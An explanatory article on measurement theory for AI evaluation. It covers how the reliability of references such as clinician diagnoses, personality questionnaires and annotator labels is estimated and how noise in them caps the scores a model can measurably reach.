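# Scoring AI judgments against unreliable reference instruments

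## References, reliability and validity

Researchers usually score an AI system's judgments by comparing them with answers from some other source: a clinician's diagnosis, a personality questionnaire, a set of human annotations, an answer key. These sources contain errors too, so a mismatch does not by itself show that the model was wrong. One photograph of a retina, from the 2026 pilot study *Diagnostic Agreement Between a General-Purpose AI Model and Retinal Specialists*, illustrates the difficulty. A retina specialist read it as age-related macular degeneration. Google's Gemini model read it as central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid beneath the retina. Anyone grading Gemini against that specialist would mark it wrong. But a second specialist gave the same diagnosis as Gemini, and the study's reference diagnosis matched them both. (Gemini's agreement with the reference was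 limited overall. On another image both specialists were right, and it took patchy atrophy for myelinated nerve fibres.)

Clinicians disagree often enough to affect scoring. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, rated recordings of simulated psychiatric interviews for 100 symptoms. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. Measured against a panel of three senior psychiatrists, individual clinicians' accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.89, and the best models, using only transcripts, reached 0.72. If a single clinician had supplied the reference, the models' scores would have depended heavily on which clinician it was.

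A *reference* is the instrument, rater, label set or answer key used to score a model's judgments. Its *reliability* is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated, and its *validity* is how well it measures what its users intend. An item's *true label* is its correct category, if it has one, whether or not anyone has observed it. A model's *true accuracy* is how often its judgments match the true labels, which can be higher or lower than how often they match the reference. *True score* is a technical term whose meaning differs from what the words suggest.

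### The classical model

In 1888 Francis Edgeworth, writing about the marking of student essays, proposed treating "the mean judgment of competent critics as the true judgment" and departures from it as errors. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom traces the most famous equation in psychological measurement to that suggestion:

observed score = true score + random error, or X = T + E

The true score T is the average a person or item would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. Nobody can repeat a measurement this way, because people remember their answers, learn and get tired. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook gave the theory its standard form, used a thought experiment instead. They imagined repeatedly asking a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations and erasing the effects of each question before asking again. If he says yes 60% of the time, his true score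 is 0.6.

Under this definition of T, the errors average zero by construction, so no data could refute the equation. T may also differ from the quantity the instrument is meant to measure. Petersen (2024) points out that other traits and systematic errors can influence the expected score, and these influences are part of T because E includes only random error. If a questionnaire overstates everyone's depression by four points, those four points are part of everyone's true score.

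Because T and E are uncorrelated, their variances add, and reliability for numerical scores is the share that belongs to T:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

An instrument's reliability depends on the population it is used in. Suppose a questionnaire's scores have a variance of 100 in the general population, of which 20 is random error. Its reliability there is 0.80. Among hospital inpatients, who all score high, the true-score variance might shrink to 20 while the error variance stays at 20. The same questionnaire would then have a reliability of 0.50.

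The ratio contains T, which nobody observes, but reliability can still be estimated from two measurements. If they share the same true score and have independent errors with equal variance, their covariance equals the variance of T, so their correlation equals the reliability. Most practical estimates use a pair of measurements that comes close to meeting these conditions.

The model applies directly to human raters. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) defines an essay's true score as its expected mark over a population of raters. Averaging k raters with independent errors raises reliability from ρ to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), the Spearman–Brown formula, so averaging two raters with a reliability of 0.60 each gives a reliability of 0.75. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that most of these evaluations assume the classical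 model without stating it.

### Three ways to estimate reliability

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores when the same people take the same instrument twice. Passing moods, lapses of attention and lucky guesses differ between the two occasions and lower the correlation, but recurring errors do not lower it, as when a badly translated question misleads the same people both times. A change that raises everyone's score by the same amount doesn't lower it either, because a correlation depends only on the ordering and spacing of people's scores. The interval between sittings also matters, and theory does not determine how long it should be. After a day people remember their answers, and after a year some of them really have changed.

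Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters judge the same items alike. Differences in strictness or attention lower it. It does not reveal errors that all the raters make because they had the same training or saw the same material. If a patient conceals heavy drinking in a recorded interview, the clinicians who watch the recording may all miss it and still show excellent agreement.

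Internal consistency can be measured in one sitting. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, rises with both the average correlation between the questions and the number of questions. Ten questions with an average correlation of about 0.10 give an alpha of roughly 0.52, but forty such questions give 0.81, even though they are still only weakly correlated. Alpha doesn't count as error anything that affects all the answers on one day. Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003) found this transient error in all three trait domains they studied, and it was especially large for affective traits, so alpha overstates reliability where mood is part of what is being measured.

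Evaluators can also learn little from alpha about the scorer, which matters now that they compute it for AI judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The version of alpha for yes-or-no items was 0.522 on the model's verdicts and 0.523 on an error-free key. In simulation, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how widely the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

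In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) built 880 raters by combining 11 open models with different prompts and scoring rules, then ran them on 189 interviews. The raters' median alpha was 0.91, but alpha had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well a rater separated people above and below the cut-off of a standard depression questionnaire. If a model scores all eight symptoms from one overall impression of the patient, alpha will be high whether or not the impression is right. Agreement between a rater's scores under different wordings of the prompt was a much better guide to how well it separated the two groups (0.71).

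### Kappa and chance agreement

For categories such as "depressed" and "not depressed", the simplest measure of agreement is the proportion of items on which two raters coincide. Two raters who both say "no" to nearly everything will coincide often without any skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall rate of positive calls but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. The table shows two pairs of raters, with each pair agreeing on 90 of 100 cases.

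| | Each rater calls 10% positive | Each rater calls 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says positive | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says positive | 5 | 5 |
| Both say negative | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

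The lower figure reflects real disagreement about positive calls, which may be the only calls that matter for a rare disorder. When the first rater of the 10% pair calls a case positive, the second agrees only half the time. This is hard to see in raw agreement, which also counts the 85 shared negatives.

But kappa also changes with how common the condition is, even when the raters' skill stays the same. Two raters who each err independently on 5% of cases agree 90.5% of the time at any prevalence. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the cases are truly positive, 0.61 if a tenth are, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. Kappas from populations with different prevalence therefore cannot be compared as measures of how careful the raters were. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a benchmark of psychiatric diagnosis by language models, reports a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, for this reason. On the table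 above, AC1 is 0.88 for the 10% pair and 0.80 for the 50% pair. This is the opposite order from kappa, and neither coefficient can replace the table of counts.

Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, can also be modest when raters often agree, if most marks are the same. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) computes it for human ratings of machine-written summaries on a seven-point scale. The raters gave exactly the same mark for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but the weighted kappa was only 0.50 because most marks were sevens. That skew might mean that the summaries were good or that the raters could not tell them apart.

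For numerical ratings, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than between raters of the same item. Krippendorff's alpha, which is different from Cronbach's alpha, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with either categorical or numerical ratings.

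### Reliable and wrong

A bathroom scale that adds five kilograms to every reading is highly reliable. Someone who weighs 70 kg might step on it three times and get 75.0, 75.1 and 74.9. Across a roomful of people, its readings would correlate almost perfectly with true weight, so the scale is valid for deciding who is heavier but not who weighs more than 80 kg.

Lin draws the same comparison for language-model raters. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well against the questionnaire. But for every 100 people, 30 screened positive on the questionnaire, while Qwen flagged 24 and Mistral flagged 80. An instrument's validity depends on its intended use, and a correlation alone is not enough to validate a cut-off.

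An offset is the milder form of the problem, since a few dozen trusted labels can largely correct it. Other instruments consistently measure the wrong thing. In *Reproducibility of Mandibular Cortical Index Classification Among Dental Examiners*, Seki, Kashima and colleagues (2026) asked eight dentists and NotebookLM, a Google AI tool, to sort 100 jaw radiographs into three classes of bone wear, twice, at least two weeks apart. The AI's two sets of answers agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.987, but its kappa with each dentist was below 0.2. The study had no bone-density scans, so it cannot show who was right, but if the dentists' classifications are at all valid, the AI was reliably measuring something different.

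Random error, for its part, weakens validity as well, because scores that are mostly noise cannot follow anything closely.

### Why raters disagree

The classical model describes random slips better than other errors. A rater misreads a line, loses concentration or clicks the wrong box. That rater would probably answer differently if shown the same item again, and averaging over repetitions or raters removes most of the error.

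Asking a rater the same question repeatedly does not remove that rater's stable tendencies. Some raters are harsh, some are lenient, and some avoid the ends of the scale. Among the 15 raters of summaries whom Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied, three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. Adjusting for severity and scale use changed the ranking of the systems being tested and put two models trained on human feedback at the top. Averaging over many raters also helps, provided they do not all err in the same direction.

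Generalisability theory extends the classical model by splitting the single error term according to where the error arises. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets it out, when every rater judges every person on every item, the reliability of comparisons between people is

σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(pi)/n_i + σ²(pr)/n_r + σ²(pir,e)/(n_i × n_r)]

where σ²(p) is the variance between people, σ²(pi) reflects people doing unusually well or badly on particular items, σ²(pr) reflects raters favouring particular people, the last term is everything left over, and n_i and n_r are the numbers of items and raters. Put in invented values of 50, 30, 10 and 10. One item and one rater give 0.50. Ten raters on that one item raise it only to 0.61, whereas ten items with one rater give 0.78. Extra raters do little when most of the error comes from the choice of items.

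A rater's harshness does not affect the result of this formula if it is the same for every patient, because comparisons between patients stay the same. It does matter when different patients get different raters or when scores are compared with a cut-off. Lin found that the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in depression scores, while stable differences between patients explained only 10.5%. On the stricter coefficient, which includes harshness, a single configuration scored 0.11, and averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three answer formats raised this to only 0.53.

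Some items have no single right answer, so disagreement about them is not error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on experts who judge the safety of mental-health chatbots, notes that schools of therapy give different accounts of what makes a reply helpful. Two experts from different schools can both be attentive, consistent and correct by their own standards. Such an item still has a true score, because the score is only an average over raters. If 60% of qualified experts approve a reply, its true score is 0.6. But the item has no true label, so a model that gives the minority answer has made no identifiable mistake.

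These causes are hard to separate in practice, and a data set with one rating per item doesn't help. Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026) got further than most in *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*. They had 228 anaesthesiologists grade the preoperative health of 20 patients from descriptions, took the most common answer as the reference, and gave each case to four AI models nine times. The models matched the reference on 15 to 18 of the cases, and their mismatches were mostly on cases where the anaesthesiologists were themselves split. The models' consistent disagreements with the reference appeared in all nine runs, which rules out random slips by the models. The repetition cannot show why the doctors split. The cases may sit on the border between two grades, or the doctors, who worked in Denmark, England and India,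 may draw that border in different places.

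## How reliable personality tests, diagnoses and annotations are

### Personality inventories

Most personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). People rate how well short statements describe them, and they usually get similar scores when they answer again. The 2000 meta-analysis *Measurement error in Big Five factors personality assessment* pooled 848 test-retest correlations. The averages were 0.76 for extraversion, 0.75 for emotional stability, 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.71 for openness and 0.69 for agreeableness. Within each trait, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14, which is larger than the 0.07 gap between the highest and lowest averages. Knowing which trait a questionnaire measures therefore tells an evaluator little about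 its reliability, and the evaluator needs the figure for the particular questionnaire, sample and interval between tests.

A long, recent inventory gave more repeatable scores over a short interval. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) gave 416 online participants the same 100 questions twice, about 13 days apart. The HEXACO covers six traits, roughly the Big Five plus honesty-humility. Retest correlations for the six trait scores, each an average of 16 answers, ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, with a median of 0.88. The median was 0.81 for the narrower four-question scales and 0.65 for single questions. The least repeatable question (0.39) was about pretending to like someone to get favours. Henry and colleagues suspect that people picture a different "someone" each time they answer it. The most repeatable question (0.84) was about finding philosophy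 boring.

Moderately shortening a personality test makes it only slightly less reliable. The 60-question HEXACO keeps ten of the longer version's questions per trait, and its median retest correlation was 0.86. Scales of two or three questions are often much less reliable. *Who feels like they belong?*, a study of college students, reported retest coefficients of 0.53 to 0.69 for two-question Big Five scales. *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood* reported correlations of 0.50 to 0.69 for three-question scales, but it was a study of personality change between two waves, so some of the shortfall may be real change.

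But a short scale can be stable. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports retests after five to six weeks. The two-question extraversion scale reached 0.80 to 0.87 across three samples, compared with 0.77 for the full-length scale. For agreeableness, the two-question figures ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, so an evaluator can't assume that a two-question scale is stable without checking.

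Longer intervals lower the correlation because people change. Henry and colleagues cite a two-year retest of three HEXACO traits in 214 Australians in their twenties:

| Trait | 13 days | 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Agreeableness | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.88 | 0.74 |

Real change and random error can be separated if the change is gradual. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a post on the psychology research blog Replication Index, discusses the psychologist James Conley's estimate that traits correlate at 0.98 from one year to the next once unreliability is removed. A scale with a reliability of 0.80 would then show a retest correlation of about 0.80 after two weeks and 0.80 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.65, after ten years. Conley had few studies longer than a decade, so the 0.98 is imprecise. The estimate would also predict a correlation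 of about 0.85 for conscientiousness after two years, well above the 0.74 in the table, perhaps because people in their twenties change faster than average. An evaluator who scores a model against five-year-old questionnaire answers is partly scoring it against traits that have since changed.

Internal consistency can also make a scale look less reliable than it is. The HEXACO's four questions on unconventionality had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.54 but a retest correlation of 0.78, because they ask about rather different things but people answer each one consistently from one test to the next. Across the 25 narrow scales, those with higher retest correlations also showed closer agreement between self-reports and other people's reports (rank correlation 0.69). Alpha from the same sample was almost unrelated to that agreement (−0.07).

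Personality scores look weakest when they are compared with other people's reports. Henry and colleagues compared their results with an earlier data set of 2,863 pairs, each pairing a student's self-report with someone else's report on that student. The two reports correlated at 0.46 for honesty-humility, 0.47 for agreeableness, 0.52 for conscientiousness, 0.56 for both extraversion and openness, and 0.61 for emotionality. For the narrow sincerity scale, the correlation was 0.20. If both reports measured the same thing and each had a reliability of 0.88, they would correlate at about 0.88. Random error of that size cannot explain the gap, so self-reports and acquaintances' reports must differ in some stable way. A model that infers personality could therefore agree well with one and poorly with the other.

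### The DSM-5 field trials

The best-known reliability figures for psychiatric diagnosis come from trials of the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes their design. At 11 academic centres, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients, more than 86% of them twice. A different clinician did the second interview four hours to two weeks after the first. That was long enough to treat the two diagnoses as independent and short enough that few patients would have recovered or fallen ill in between.

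The organisers wanted conditions close to ordinary practice. Clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way and then went through a computerised checklist of symptoms. They did not know the patients' earlier diagnoses, and they received only training that would be available to any clinician once the manual was published. The trials kept patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms in the sample. They also oversampled patients with rarer diagnoses and then weighted the results to match each clinic's population.

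Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report kappas, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, for 23 diagnoses. These are some of the results for adults:

| Diagnosis | Kappa (95% confidence interval) | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 0.63, 0.69 |
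| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 (0.43 to 0.66) | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 (0.27 to 0.54) | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | 0.20 |

Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients receive a given diagnosis. With a kappa of 0.28, a patient who receives the diagnosis from the first clinician has a 50% chance of receiving it from the second, and a patient who does not has a 22% chance. With a kappa of 0.67, the chances are 77% and 10%.

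Regier and colleagues point to patients who have several disorders at once to explain the depression result. One clinician may find that such a patient meets the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and record all four. Another may decide that post-traumatic stress accounts for all the symptoms and record only that. The two clinicians then agree on one diagnosis and disagree on the other three. The trials did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the figures from the Houston site, where the same pool of clinicians interviewing the same patients reached 0.69 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.25 for depression. Those figures also make carelessness an unlikely cause. New wording does not explain the result either, because the criteria for major depression had not changed from the previous edition.

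The good result for post-traumatic stress disorder may not apply in other settings. Both sites that tested it included veterans' hospitals, and more than 40% of their patients had the diagnosis. Results for some other disorders differed greatly between sites. The two sites' confidence intervals for bipolar I disorder do not overlap, and Regier and colleagues advise caution with the pooled figure.

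Standardising the interview seems to raise agreement. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) gave 60 people a standardised interview twice, about nine days apart. For major depression, 17 people met the criteria both times, 37 met them neither time, and 6 met them only once, which gives a kappa of 0.77. The sample was small (the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.95), and the interview asked whether people had been depressed at any time in their lives rather than now. Standardisation also did not produce high agreement for every disorder, as the kappa for social anxiety disorder was only 0.29. Still, a diagnosis of depression can be a very different reference depending on the kind of interview that produced it, so an evaluator should find out which kind was used.

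### The dispute over acceptable kappas

Before the results came out, the trials' designers prepared psychiatrists for low numbers by arguing that a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous, that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They based this on comparisons with the rest of medicine, where few researchers had sent the same patients to two doctors. Kappas in the existing studies were 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

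Researchers who had run the DSM-III trials three decades earlier objected that, by the standard they had used, any kappa below 0.4 was poor. Their own trials had produced an overall kappa of 0.66 when two clinicians saw patients separately, so they thought at least 0.6 was achievable in ordinary practice. They also noted that the skin-infection researchers had called their own result poor.

The designers replied that the old figures from the DSM-III trials were probably inflated. Clinicians in those trials chose which patients to include, and nobody ensured that the two interviews were independent. Only three diagnoses had 25 or more cases. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, but each was based on three patients or fewer.

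David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had "good to very good reliability". That is true of 14 of the 23 if "good" starts at 0.40 and values from 0.20 to 0.39 are labeled "questionable". *Causality in Psychiatry* reports the critic Stijn Vanheule's complaint that earlier DSM studies had given the same ranges less favorable labels. In the collection *DSM-5*, the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller called the reliability of the depression criteria "very disappointing".

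The designers make the stronger argument about the older trials, whose samples were too small and too highly selected to serve as a benchmark. Even so, a reliability of 0.28 is too low for scoring a model. A doctor can see a patient again and revise the diagnosis, as Regier and colleagues suggest may be necessary for some disorders, but a data set built from single interviews keeps the first clinician's diagnosis.

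### Medical images

Everyone who reads a medical image sees the same material, but a patient may mention a symptom to one clinician and not to another. Psychiatric News explained in its coverage of the field trials that studies in which several raters review identical material leave out this source of disagreement, so they tend to find higher agreement.

Agreement on images varies widely. In *Observer agreement in evaluating coronary angiograms* (1975), Detre and colleagues examined 15 features of X-ray images of the heart's arteries. For most features, agreement was about midway between chance and perfect, a kappa of around 0.5.

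Diagnoses of blood clots in the lungs are among the more reliable. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026), three senior radiologists judged whether each CT scan showed a clot, using scans of 600 patients from three hospitals in Xinjiang, China. Their pairwise kappas were 0.867, 0.879 and 0.894. Since 45% of the patients had clots, the lowest kappa means that two radiologists disagreed on about 40 of the 600 scans.

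Those figures overstate agreement in everyday work, because the researchers left out scans on which the radiologists could not reach a confident consensus. If they had kept 60 such scans and two radiologists had agreed on half of them, a kappa of 0.87 would have fallen to about 0.79. The paper also reports 43 errors by the AI system, but the sensitivity and specificity it gives for the same system imply about 115. That inconsistency does not directly affect the radiologists' kappas, but it is a reason to want a second study before relying on them.

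### Annotations

Annotators of text usually have less training than radiologists and vaguer categories to apply. In *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon asked crowd workers whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack. The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45. At least ten workers judged each comment, and averaging their judgments improves reliability a great deal. If we treat 0.45 as the reliability of one worker and assume that the workers' errors are independent, which is doubtful, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.89 for the average of ten.

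Preference labels, in which people choose the better of two AI answers, are about as noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the annotators who supplied training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the first group's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not visibly improve consistency. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 72.6% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.45.

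Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found similar agreement on the factual accuracy of summaries (a weighted kappa of 0.50), even though raters can check a summary against its source.

### Reading the figures side by side

| Reference | Kind of reliability | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five scales, pooled studies | Test-retest correlation | 0.69 to 0.76 | *Measurement error in Big Five factors personality assessment* |
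| HEXACO, 100 questions | Test-retest correlation, 13 days | 0.86 to 0.92 | Henry and colleagues |
| HEXACO, self and another person | Correlation between two reports | 0.46 to 0.61 | Henry and colleagues |
| Big Five, two questions per trait | Test-retest intraclass correlation | 0.53 to 0.69 | *Who feels like they belong?* |
| Major depression, usual interview | Kappa, two clinicians interviewing separately | 0.28 | Regier and colleagues |
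| Post-traumatic stress disorder, usual interview | Kappa, two clinicians interviewing separately | 0.67 | Regier and colleagues |
| Major depression, standardised interview | Kappa, two interviews | 0.77 | Hoyer and colleagues |
| Coronary angiograms | Agreement between readers of the same images | About 0.5 | Detre and colleagues |
| Pulmonary embolism on CT | Kappa, readers of the same scans | 0.87 to 0.89 | Tudi and colleagues |
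| Personal attacks in online comments | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | Wulczyn and colleagues |
| Preference between AI answers | Raw agreement | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Factual accuracy of AI summaries | Weighted kappa | 0.50 | Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish |

The numbers in the third column can't be used to rank these references because they measure different things. The preference labels look far better than the personal-attack labels only because 72.6% includes agreement by chance. The HEXACO figure describes one person answering the same questions twice, while the field-trial figures include differences between two clinicians and between two conversations. The radiologists read the same scans, and their agreement might have been lower if each had ordered a new one.

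A HEXACO trait score also averages 16 answers, whereas a diagnosis is one yes-or-no verdict. A typical single HEXACO question, at 0.65, is about as repeatable as a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, although a correlation and a kappa are only loosely comparable.

Reliability depends on the people or items in the study. To measure how noisy a reference is in a particular test set, an evaluator should have a second rater judge a random sample of that set, or give the questionnaire again to some of the same people.

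## How noise in the reference limits a model's score

An evaluator who knows how reliable a reference is can use short formulas to calculate the highest score a model could get against it, and how much noise shrinks the measured gap between two models. The formulas all assume that the reference's errors are random and unrelated to the model's.

### Correlations

Suppose a model rates people's extraversion, and an evaluator correlates its ratings M with questionnaire scores X. Each is a true score plus random error, so M = T_M + E_M and X = T_X + E_X. The errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, so the covariance of M and X equals the covariance of T_M and T_X. But the errors do widen the spread of both sets of scores. The standard deviation of X is that of T_X divided by the square root of X's reliability, and the same holds for M. A correlation is a covariance divided by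 the two standard deviations, which gives the attenuation formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model × reliability of the reference)

The "true correlation" is the correlation between T_M and T_X. If it is 0.80, and the reliabilities are 0.90 for the model and 0.70 for the questionnaire, the evaluator will observe a correlation of about 0.63.

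If a model predicts the questionnaire's true score perfectly, the true correlation and the model's reliability are both 1, so its observed correlation with the questionnaire is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.81, the highest possible correlation is 0.90. Two sittings of the questionnaire correlate at only 0.81 because both contain error, so a model's scores can correlate more strongly with one sitting than a second sitting does.

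Because the ceiling is the square root of the reference's reliability, a moderately unreliable reference lowers it less than the reliability figure might suggest. A typical HEXACO trait score has a reliability of 0.88, which gives a ceiling of 0.94. A typical single HEXACO question has a reliability of 0.65 and a ceiling of 0.81, and the least reliable of the two-question Big Five scales described earlier has a reliability of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.73. These are long-run values, so a small sample can exceed them by luck. With 50 people and a ceiling of 0.90, a perfect model's observed correlation would usually fall between 0.83 and 0.94.

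The model's own noise is harder to measure because repeating the same prompt can miss some of it. Lin found that reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed about 21% of the decisions about whom to flag for depression, even when every rater had to flag the same number of people. A language model that gets the same prompt twice may still give nearly the same answer, which suggests a reliability close to 1.

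Lin's coefficient of 0.11 for a single configuration is too low for the attenuation formula because it includes harshness, which doesn't affect correlations. Leaving harshness out gives roughly 0.34, which is the share of variance from stable differences between patients (10.5%) divided by the share from all components involving patients (31%). The square root of 0.34 is 0.58, so a configuration picked at random would correlate with the questionnaire about 0.58 times as strongly as an average over all possible configurations would. An evaluator who cares about one fixed configuration can instead treat its quirks as part of its true score. This lowers the true correlation but doesn't change the observed one.

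*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a study of psychosis risk, used a language model to estimate total scores on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale from 374 interview transcripts. The estimates correlated at 0.58 with the actual scores. The paper cites a 1993 study in which raters' scores correlated at 0.62 with their own scores at another time, and different raters reached an intraclass correlation of 0.70. A model as accurate as one human rater would correlate with another rater at about the reliability, so 0.58 puts the model slightly below a single rater. It is much further below the ceiling for a perfect model, which would be 0.79 or 0.84 depending on which reliability figure is used. Both comparisons are rough because the 1993 patients were a different population and some of them may have changed between ratings.

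The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.73 between model and reference, but this probably describes the reliability of the model's and the clinician's scores averaged together, so it should not be compared with the 0.70 for a single human. For two raters, the intraclass correlation of a single rating cannot be meaningfully higher than the ordinary correlation, which here is 0.58. Putting 0.58 into the Spearman–Brown formula for an average of two ratings gives 0.73.

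### Two-way labels

For yes-or-no labels, let a be the model's true accuracy and q the probability that a reference label is right. The model matches the reference when both are right, which happens with probability aq, or when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)(1 − q). Two wrong answers must coincide because there are only two options. So

expected match = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = ½ + (2q − 1)(a − ½)

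In the second form, noise multiplies each score's distance from 0.5 by 2q − 1. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 against any such reference, and a perfect model scores q.

| Model's true accuracy | Score if q = 1 | Score if q = 0.9 | Score if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

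Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect model would agree with either rater on 90% of them.

The table also shows that a list of a model's "errors" can be misleading. At q = 0.9, a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 disagrees with the reference on 14% of items. The model is right and the reference is wrong on 9.5% of items, and the reverse is true on 4.5%. About two thirds of the model's apparent mistakes are therefore errors in the reference, and this share grows as models improve.

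An evaluator can estimate q from how often two equally accurate raters agree, because 2q − 1 is the square root of (2 × agreement − 1). The annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of their preferences between two answers. If every pair had a truly better answer and the annotators' errors were independent, each annotator would have been right about 84% of the time, and a perfect judge would match any one of them at that rate. It is doubtful that every pair has a truly better answer, so 84% is only a guide.

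The ceiling can be far lower for measures that focus on a rare category. Suppose 5% of patients have a disorder and the reference is right 95% of the time for patients with and without it. Out of 10,000 patients, the reference correctly labels 475 of the 500 who have the disorder, but it also gives the diagnosis to 475 of the 9,500 who don't. A perfect model agrees with only 475 of the reference's 950 positive labels, so its measured sensitivity is 50%, even though it matches the reference on 95% of all patients.

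### Differences between models

Label noise also multiplies the gap between two models by 2q − 1. True accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85 become scores of 0.82 and 0.78 at q = 0.9, and 0.66 and 0.64 at q = 0.7. Detecting the smaller gap takes more items, but the better model still scores higher on average as long as q is above 0.5 and the labels are equally accurate on items that are easy and hard for each model.

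Suppose an evaluator tests both models on the same items, with only the better model right on 10% of them and only the weaker model right on 5%. The table gives the approximate number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Accuracy of the reference labels (q) | Expected gap in scores | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 points | 470 |
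| 0.9 | 4 points | 730 |
| 0.8 | 3 points | 1,300 |
| 0.7 | 2 points | 2,900 |

The number of items needed to tell two models apart grows roughly as 1 / (2q − 1)², where q is the probability that a reference label is correct. A benchmark that is large enough with clean labels may therefore be too small with noisy ones, and the evaluator may conclude that the models are equally good. Adding items solves this problem, but it doesn't raise the score of a perfect model, which is still 0.90 at q = 0.9 even with a million items.

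### Is inter-rater agreement the ceiling?

The agreement rate between two human raters is the score to expect from a model that is as accurate as a typical rater. A perfect model can exceed it, though researchers often treat it as the most that a machine can achieve. By the formulas above, if two raters are each right with probability q, a model with a true accuracy of q would agree with either of them as often as they agree with each other. A more accurate model would score higher.

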